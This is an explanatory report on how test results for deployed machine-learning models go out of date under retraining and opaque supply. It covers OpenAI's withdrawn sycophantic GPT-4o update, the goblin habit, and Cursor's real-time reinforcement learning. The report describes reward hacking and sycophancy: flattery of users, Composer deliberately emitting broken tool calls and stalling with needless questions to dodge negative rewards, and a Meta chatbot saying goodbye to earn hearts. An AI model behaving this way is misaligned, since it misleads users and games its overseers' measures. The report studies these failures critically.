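# Risks from fast, large-scale retraining of deployed machine-learning systems and from opaque third-party models

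## What a test of a model establishes, and how it goes out of date

Machine-learning systems now make or inform decisions in lending, medicine, policing, law and software development. Each contains a model, a program whose outputs depend on numbers called weights, which training adjusts to fit a body of data. Reading the weights seldom reveals what the model will do, so the case for using a system rests mostly on tests, in which people give the model examples and check its outputs. Testing takes days or weeks, but use continues for months or years, during which the builder may retrain the model, changing its weights with new data. The deployer, the organisation that relies on the system, may also have bought the model from a supplier that does not share the weights, the training data or the record of changes. In either case, the deployer may have test results for a model it no longer uses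 or never used.

### What validation shows

An invented bank wants a model to flag loan applicants who will probably default within a year. Before switching on version 3.1, its analysts collect 20,000 loans from 2024 that were not used in training. Of these, 1,000 ended in default. Version 3.1 flags 720 of the 1,000 defaulters, or 72%, and 1,900 of the 19,000 borrowers who repaid, or 10%. The bank had decided beforehand that the model must catch at least 65% of defaulters and flag no more than 12% of borrowers who repaid. The model meets both requirements, and the sampling error on the 72% figure, about three points either way, is too small to put the result in doubt.

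The bank now knows that one version of the model met the chosen thresholds on two chosen measures when tested on one set of loans. This result is the model's validated behaviour, meaning what the tests that justified its use showed it to do. For each measure *m*, the analysts have evidence that *m*(*θ*, *P*) is on the right side of the threshold *τ*, where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *P* for the population that the test loans came from. Anything the bank believes about how the model will perform on next year's applicants is inferred from this result, and the inference depends on *θ* and *P* staying roughly the same.

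A test result can fail to hold for the system in use in three ways. The applicants or the economy may change, which changes *P*. Somebody may retrain the model, which changes *θ*. Or the supplier may have been running a different model all along, so the test never measured the *θ* in service. In every case the report remains an accurate account of the 2024 test, which is part of the problem, because a later reader will see nothing wrong with it.

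### Data drift and behaviour drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, while the model stays the same. The bank might start lending to younger customers, whose applications differ from those of 2024. Or a recession might double the default rate among people with the same incomes and debts as before (statisticians often call this concept drift). If defaults rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in 20,000 loans and the model still catches 72% of defaulters, it misses 560 of them instead of 280. A recession would probably also make the model worse at telling good borrowers from bad, so it would miss even more.

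Behaviour drift is a change in the system's behaviour from what was validated, caused by somebody changing the model. If the bank retrains on 2025 loans, version 3.2 will score some applications differently, and much of that difference is intended. Some of it may be regression, where the new version does worse at something the earlier one got right. For example, version 3.2 could raise the overall share of defaulters caught to 74% but catch only 50% of self-employed defaulters, down from 70% in version 3.1, and the overall score alone would not show that decline.

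Both kinds of drift show up at the lending desk as more bad loans. The analysts can tell them apart by running the old 20,000 loans through the system again. If the flags are the same as before, the model probably hasn't changed and the world has. If they differ, somebody has changed the system. The rerun takes an afternoon, whereas data drift that alters how applications relate to defaults shows up only as new loans fail, which can take a year.

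A language model may answer the same question differently on each run, so a comparison needs many answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes a way to do this using only inputs and outputs. The tester estimates the distribution of responses under a given condition and computes its distance either from the distribution at the previous check, *D*(*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁), or from the one recorded at the start, *D*(*p*ₜ, *p*₀). Ten updates can each change the model too little to trigger an alarm but together move it far from the version that passed, and only a comparison with the starting distribution will catch that. Neither distance shows whether the change was harmful, so a person still has to look at the answers.

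Retraining is also the usual remedy for data drift. If a bank never retrains its model, its applicants come to differ from the people in the data used to build and test it, and the original validation goes out of date. Retraining can correct for the drift but changes the model, so the old test results no longer apply and the bank has to test again.

### From frozen models to online learning

Systems differ in how often their weights change. At one extreme are frozen models, whose weights stay fixed after training. Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual life of a large language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the evaluation useful because the model tested is then meant to be the model deployed. But it also prevents the model from learning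 after training, so a coding assistant that finished training in January has no information about a software library released in March, and will repeat a mistake however often its users correct it.

Under scheduled retraining, the bank might refit its model every quarter, save the result as a checkpoint (one stored version of the weights) and put that checkpoint through the same tests before it replaces the old one. The bank then knows when each validation will go out of date. Online learning retrains the model continuously, or in short cycles, on data from the system's own use. This leaves less time for testing, and for some measures it leaves none. A loan takes up to a year to default, so a bank that updated its model daily would have replaced it hundreds of times before learning how any one version's loans had turned out.

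Barez imagines a coding assistant that learns this way. At release it refuses to write malware. Users, many of them security professionals with honest reasons, push back on refusals, and the model learns that agreeing tends to leave people satisfied. Over thousands of conversations its threshold for refusing shifts, with no attacker involved. This is a thought experiment without measurements, but training does store a model's habit of refusing in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so an update aimed at one can disturb the other. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points to an actual case of such spillover from ordinary training. Developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality, and the model began to mention goblins more often, a change no one would have thought to test for.

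In 2026 the weights of most leading language models still stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. If it did, the article says, hostile users could teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its earlier training. The article also quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warns that if models do keep learning after release, the earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". It adds that social media feeds, which adjust to each user in real time, have learned in roughly this way for years.

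Even a model with fixed weights can soon be replaced by a new version. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new or updated models in a single week around the start of September 2026. The report said managers at client companies were spending considerable time comparing prices and abilities, and one startup's chief executive called "model fatigue" a real problem. A deployer that takes six weeks to validate a model may finish just as the next version comes out.

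Some products are updated even more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can ship a retrained version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Trajectory, a newer company, sells other companies the means to train models on their own usage. Its early customers include Harvey, which makes legal software, and Decagon, which works in customer support. The trade publication MediaPost reports that training is now weekly and that Trajectory aims for updates every hour or after every interaction. Trajectory's co-founder Ronak Malde was more guarded in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). He called the present state "pseudo-continual" because the data arrive through use but the updates still run in offline batches, after which engineers upload the model again.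 Working in batches leaves time for checks. According to AI Engineer, Trajectory's customers choose which data enter training and run each update through their own tests and approvals before it goes live. For Harvey's product, that approval would come from Harvey rather than from the law firms that use it.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A system can also start behaving differently without any change to its weights. For example, a chatbot that greets a returning user by name has usually read a stored note. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where such adaptation happens and how long it lasts. Their lowest level is a frozen system, and the three levels above it are forms of continual learning (CL).

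| Level | What changes during use | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Each query stands alone |
| CL1, in-context | The conversation so far, which the model reads before each reply | Until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | An external store, such as saved memories, files or retrieved documents | Across sessions |
| CL3, parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions |

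They write the system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s* as *z*ₛ,ₜ and its answer to an input *x* as a draw from *p*(· | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*). In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the distribution of answers depends on the input alone and one test can apply to every user. At any level above frozen, the distribution for the same input can differ from one day to the next or between customers' copies. A test at release examines the system only in its initial state, *z*₀,₀.

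CL1 and CL2 are already in wide use, and their effects matter in practice. Language models lose accuracy as conversations grow very long, and a patient user can sometimes get a model to do what it first refused within a single session. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an experiment on the storage-based level with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents receive feedback after each task, which in its weakest form is a single bit recording whether the final state of a database was right or wrong. Their weights are frozen, so anything they learn from the feedback goes into memory. It is less certain how much today's systems gain from experience. Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* reports little sign of improvement when AI systems play a complex board game repeatedly. That is only mildly reassuring for validation,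 since a system can change without getting better.

How hard a change is to undo also depends on where it is stored. Somebody can delete a bad document from the store, but Barez points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights. An operator who has kept an old checkpoint can restore it, but then loses everything the model has learned since.

Two common kinds of change fall outside the four levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases and fine-tuning started by a user because these are deliberate, one-off acts, and they describe changes to weights after deployment as still under research. Cursor's practice is hard to classify this way. Each checkpoint is a release with its own tests, but a customer who receives several a day has a model whose weights keep changing in response to use. Edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that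 a supplier places before the user's text, are also deliberate, as are changes to the filters around a model or to the rules that route requests between models. A supplier can make any of these changes in minutes, and a deployer's earlier test results may no longer apply afterwards.

### What the deployer can see

Suppose the bank rents its loan model from a supplier. It has black-box access, meaning it can only send applications and read scores. It can still test the model on its 20,000 old loans if the contract and the price per query allow, and that test is very useful. But without the weights, the bank cannot keep a copy of version 3.1 to go back to once the supplier withdraws it. Without the training data, it cannot tell whether its test loans were among the training examples, in which case the 72% overstates how well the model performs. If documentation is missing, the bank has to guess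 which kinds of borrower the supplier tested, and by what measure. If the supplier gives no notice of changes, the bank does not know when to test again, and without a right to audit, it has to take the supplier's word on all of this. Opacity means a lack of access to weights, training data, methods or change history.

Fuller access comes in several forms, which can't be ranked simply from least to most. A supplier may expose the probabilities behind each answer, or hand over the weights, which is often called white-box access. It may instead open its records and let its engineers answer questions. A bank that downloads a model with public weights has complete control over the version it uses but may know nothing about the training data, while an inspector with every document may never have run the model. For a system that keeps learning, Barez argues that auditors would need continuing access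 to the training data, the way updates work and the current weights, which is far more intrusive than an inspection before release.

Even a modest disclosure would establish which model is in service. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience and is made without public disclosure. An unannounced change to a safety filter counts, even if the model's weights stay the same. The paper describes two properties that would let outsiders keep track of versions. Under "snapshot binding", a safety evaluation names a permanent identifier for the exact version tested, and customers can call that version by the same identifier. The second property lets an outsider start from a response and find the evaluation of the version that produced it, using only public information. With such identifiers, the invented bank could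 contract for version 3.1 rather than for "the supplier's credit model". Only the more specific contract forbids model substitution, where a supplier serves a different or cheaper model under the advertised name, and the bank would still need a way to check.

### The NIST list of AI-specific risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes an appendix of risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software. One is that changes during training, intentional or not, "may fundamentally alter AI system performance". Others are that training data may become outdated for the setting in which people use the system, and that systems may need more frequent maintenance because of "data, model, or concept drift". The list also includes increased opacity and the difficulty of deciding what to test, since AI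 systems are not subject to the same controls as ordinary code.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from the same framework, warns that the organisation developing a system may measure risk differently from the organisation using it, and may not be open about its methods. It adds that some risks are latent at an early stage and can grow as systems adapt. It treats inscrutability as a separate difficulty, which can result from a model's limited explainability as well as from poor documentation. The distinction is useful to a deployer because a model might be hard to understand even if its supplier handed over every file it owns.

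The NIST framework describes the bank's situation fairly well, but the bank would have to decide for itself how large a change should void an old test and how soon a supplier should report a change. NIST wrote the framework to be non-prescriptive and leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. It is now revising the framework.

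## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within five days because it was sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear when the facts or their own interests call for a different answer. OpenAI published two explanations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), later added accounts from current and former employees. Opacity cannot explain the failure, since OpenAI owned the weights and the training data and could run any test.

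### From rollout to rollback

For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. The version they chose was called HH internally. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing it to all users on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had improved intelligence and personality, but the release notes gave few details.

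Users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes more worrying replies, with Reddit users discussing how the chatbot cheered people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

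Staff watched the early usage for two days and by Sunday 27 April had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Altman posted that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

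The system prompt, which OpenAI changed as its first remedy, may also have contributed to the problem. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In its longer explanation, OpenAI attributes the problem to training and mentions the prompt only as a fix. Users received the new weights and the prompt together, so their complaints cannot show how much each contributed.

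### How the reward signals combined

To train an update, OpenAI takes a pre-trained model, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and these weights affect which answers score highest.

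The April version combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The model can give a candid answer that sets out the risks or a flattering one that praises the user's courage. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. A third signal, for how well an answer suits what the system remembers about the user, scores them 0.5 and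 0.9. The total score is the weighted sum of the three. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time.

| Recipe | Weights (main, thumbs, memory) | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.6% |
| Thumbs added | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 6% |
| Memory added | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4% |
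| Both added | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 33% |

With either new signal alone, the candid answer still scores higher. With both, the main signal has less than half the weight and the flattering answer scores higher by 0.15. A team that tested each change separately and checked only which answer scored higher would have approved both. As the last column shows, either change alone makes flattery several times more common than under the old recipe, which would have given some warning, but only to a team that measured flattery.

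The last column uses a formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. An idealised version of this training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to one, where *r* is the answer's total score and *β* is how hard training pushes towards high scores (10 in the table). They prove that training increases agreement with users' false beliefs exactly when, among the original model's answers, agreement has a positive covariance with *e*^(*βr*). When *β* is small, this happens if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When *β* is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may be enough to increase agreement, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The effect nearly vanishes if the original model is so sure of a fact that it almost never agrees with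 the error. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start.

It is less clear how strongly real users' ratings favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to examine three datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the gaps were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. A result from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, fits OpenAI's explanation better. The gap there reached 23.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena's votes are probably the most similar to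 ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The same study, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, makes memory a more plausible contributor than it seemed in 2025. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Across the 14 models in the study, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

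### Why the checks did not stop it

The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results were generally good. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured it, so there was no threshold that a candidate model could fail. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

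The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A flattering chatbot mainly endangers people who ask in good faith, and its replies may not violate any policy. OpenAI had some tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

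In the A/B test, OpenAI gave candidates to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return each day. But training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, which the A/B test also counted as a measure of success. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but was weaker evidence that the answers had improved.

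*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta experiment that shows this problem. Three versions of a chatbot model were trained with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but with different weights (0, 0.1 and 0.3) on a reward for answers likely to receive a heart emoji. In a live A/B test, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the 0.3 version received 28% more, but their scores from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Choosing by hearts alone would have meant releasing the version that scored lowest for helpfulness. Because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, that version had also begun saying goodbye too often, a small case of reward hacking.

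Small trials also miss rare events. Users put hearts on only about one in a thousand of Meta's messages, so the 9.7% increase was barely distinguishable from chance even with a million prompts in each group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to tell whether a new version was making them worse. A short trial also wouldn't show how using a flattering chatbot every day for months affects someone. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

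Only the expert trials detected the problem. Before each release, experienced staff talk to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had a specific warning about sycophancy.

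OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post that shares OpenAI's title). That seems right, although the experts had only an impression to set against measured gains in usage. A sycophancy score would have given them quantitative evidence too.

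### One default for 500 million people

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and most had not chosen a particular version of the model. Even if each visited only once a week, about 70 million people a day would have used the new default. OpenAI went from a small trial to all users in two days, which left little time to study a larger group. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the fault sooner, since the trial users had liked HH. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant can't easily know that the chatbot is telling everyone the same thing. Users discovered this by posting and comparing their conversations, which was easier once millions had the same version.

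OpenAI could undo the release because it had kept the earlier checkpoint, a late-March version known internally as GG. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic in his post on Sunday. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose it over an older version because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but it left hundreds of millions of people with a model that OpenAI already knew was too eager to please.

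This also makes it hard to say how much harm HH did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. But HH was in general use for only a few days, and Altman had been receiving strange emails from enthralled users since March, so the cases are better evidence about a series of updates than about HH alone.

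### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to offer volunteers an early trial, give expert testing more weight, and explain the known limits of even small updates when announcing them.

OpenAI's clearest follow-through came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These improvements are large, but some drop in measured sycophancy was to be expected because OpenAI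 had trained the model to lower a sycophancy score. The essay *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the change in the short term but warns that training against visible flattery may eventually produce flattery that users do not notice.

OpenAI also widened its tests to cover users' wellbeing. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to an October update that reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. By 2026 the company was publishing results for routine updates, as it had promised. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, includes long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but has no separate section on sycophancy.

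That report describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. On the simulated self-harm conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June version to 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant regression. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its online trials, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. The simulations were deliberately difficult, so the live result may be the better guide to ordinary use. Unlike in 2025, OpenAI had a test for this behaviour and published the unfavourable result. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether qualitative doubts now block launches, because unreleased versions leave little public trace.

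OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026).

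### The goblins

OpenAI had also promised users a choice of default personalities, saying that one default could not suit everyone. One it later offered, "Nerdy", was the source of the goblins mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A safety researcher who had noticed a few instances asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal tics, but the numbers did not seem alarming.

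Investigators found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of goblins rose again. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. They then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, so a test limited to the Nerdy personality would have missed the spread.

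The April update changed ChatGPT's manner so abruptly that users noticed within hours, and restoring an old checkpoint removed most of the change. The habit of mentioning goblins, by contrast, built up over several models, and no single reply looked like a fault. OpenAI also used its models' answers as examples for further fine-tuning, which created a feedback loop in which a habit rewarded in one round of training became material for the next. Researchers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

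OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

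## Cursor's coding models, retrained on their users' reactions

The coding models in the Cursor editor can change several times a day, whereas ChatGPT's goblins spread over several releases and many months. Cursor uses a method that Jackson and colleagues call real-time reinforcement learning. The model answers real users, software turns their reactions into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights to earn more rewards. Cursor applied the method first to Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and by March 2026 to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor is now called Grok Build. Cursor published its accounts of the method before the sale.

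### When Tab should suggest nothing

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. When the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *q*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25. This is positive only when *q* is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward learns to show nothing below that level. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on a suggestion's size and on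 whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. The accept rate alone would have been weaker evidence of improvement, because a model can raise it by offering only the most obvious completions.

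### On-policy data and the pressure for speed

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a model chooses its actions, and it changes whenever the weights do. Data are on-policy if they come from the same version of the model that is now in training. The need for such data follows from the formula that Cursor used to improve Tab. Let *s* be the state of the programmer's code, *a* the model's action, *R* the reward and *π* the policy. The direction in which to move the weights *θ* is then

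∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)]

where *J* is the average reward and E is an average over the actions that the current policy takes. Roughly, training makes an action more likely if a high reward followed it and less likely if a low one did. After an update, the stored actions come from the previous policy, so averaging over them no longer gives the right direction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coding agent asks a clarifying question in 5% of its sessions, and that these questions earn an average reward of 0.6, against 0.5 for going straight to an edit. Training raises the share of questions to 20%. Many of the extra questions are needless and annoy users, so the average reward for a question falls to 0.4. Training on fresh data would now lower the share of questions, but training on the old data, in which questions still average 0.6, would raise it further.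 Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason to retrain Composer quickly, warning that stale data make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Engineers can reweight old data to correct for the change in the model's behaviour, but the estimates get noisier as the new model diverges from the old one.

A company that trains in a simulator can generate fresh data at any time by running the newest model on practice tasks. Composer gets much of its training this way. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes servers that load new weights while the model is partway through a task, to keep the data close to on-policy. To get fresh data from real users, Cursor has to deploy the new model.

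This means that longer testing slows training. A team that reviewed each version for a week would complete one update in the time it could complete 33 on a five-hour cycle. As a compromise, it could give each new checkpoint to a small share of users and leave everyone else on a version that had passed longer tests. One per cent of Tab's traffic would still supply four million requests a day. The compromise would probably slow Composer's training more than Tab's, because Composer's reward signal is noisy and its training needs large batches of data.

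### The five-hour cycle

A Composer cycle starts with a checkpoint already in use. Cursor records how users respond to it, collecting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), and converts the responses into reward signals. Training then adjusts all the model's weights, producing a new checkpoint, which Cursor tests for unexpected regressions. If the tests show no significant regression, the company deploys the new checkpoint and begins collecting reactions to it.

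The whole process takes about five hours for Composer. Most of its tasks are short, so users react within an hour of an edit. For Tab, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Programmers accept or ignore a suggestion almost at once, and Tab's 400 million requests a day amount to about 25 million every 1.5 hours. The two durations are not quite comparable, because Cursor does not mention testing before each release in its account of Tab.

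Composer's main test is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The requests in CursorBench are short and often vague, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists five tests of behaviour. They cover how the model handles ambiguous requests, whether it follows instructions, whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question, how good its code and comments are, and how it responds to interruptions.

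Cursor releases the new checkpoints under "Auto", a setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user. A software company that tried the product for two weeks before buying it could therefore have tested up to 67 different checkpoints under one name. The company would learn something about Cursor's general standard of work, but it could not validate the version its programmers would use in the third week.

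Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, and the fall in latency is big enough for users to notice. The post omits sample sizes, margins of error, and how long an edit had to survive to count. The first two measures are also probably close to what training rewarded. OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness, because it counted the thumbs-up ratings used in training.

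The share of edits that users keep can rise while the amount of useful work falls. In an invented example, a model receives 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones. If the model attempts everything, users keep 74 of 100 edits. If it avoids half the hard requests, they keep 64 of 80, so the share rises from 74% to 80% but users have ten fewer finished edits. Cursor does not report how many edits the model attempted in the A/B test, and Composer did at one stage learn to avoid hard edits.

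### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Sometimes it writes a malformed call that cannot run. Cursor at first discarded examples containing such calls from the training data. Composer then learned to produce a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

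Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely and other responses more likely. The broken call becomes more likely because training never lowers its probability, even though nothing rewarded it directly. Tab's reward worked the same way, since showing nothing earned 0 and the model learned to show nothing when its chances were poor. Cursor wanted that behaviour from Tab, but a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug isn't helped by a deliberate failure.

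Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the invented example, a broken call would now earn −1, worse than the −0.6 expected from trying. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how anyone discovered the trick.

The other hack involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. This was harder to correct because some questions are useful. If a programmer writes "clean up the login code", it may be sensible to ask which part, and Cursor did not want a model that rushed into editing. But the reward did not penalize questions, however many Composer asked. Without a correction, the share of sessions with edits would have fallen steeply.

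Cursor's engineers caught the problem by monitoring that share over time, and they changed the reward until the share stabilised. They have not published the new formula. One option would be a small penalty for each question. With the same rewards of 1 and −1 and no penalty for questions, the model maximises its expected reward by asking whenever its chance of a successful edit is below 50%. A penalty of 0.3 per question lowers that threshold to 35%. Somebody still has to choose the penalty, and if it is too high, the model will guess what users meant instead of asking.

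The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes other unwanted habits that Cursor found while training the model. Composer 2 began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watches for such habits during training and adds rewards or penalties as needed. This depends on someone checking, and it seems to work for habits that an engineer can recognise in a transcript or a chart.

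### Would users expose the cheating?

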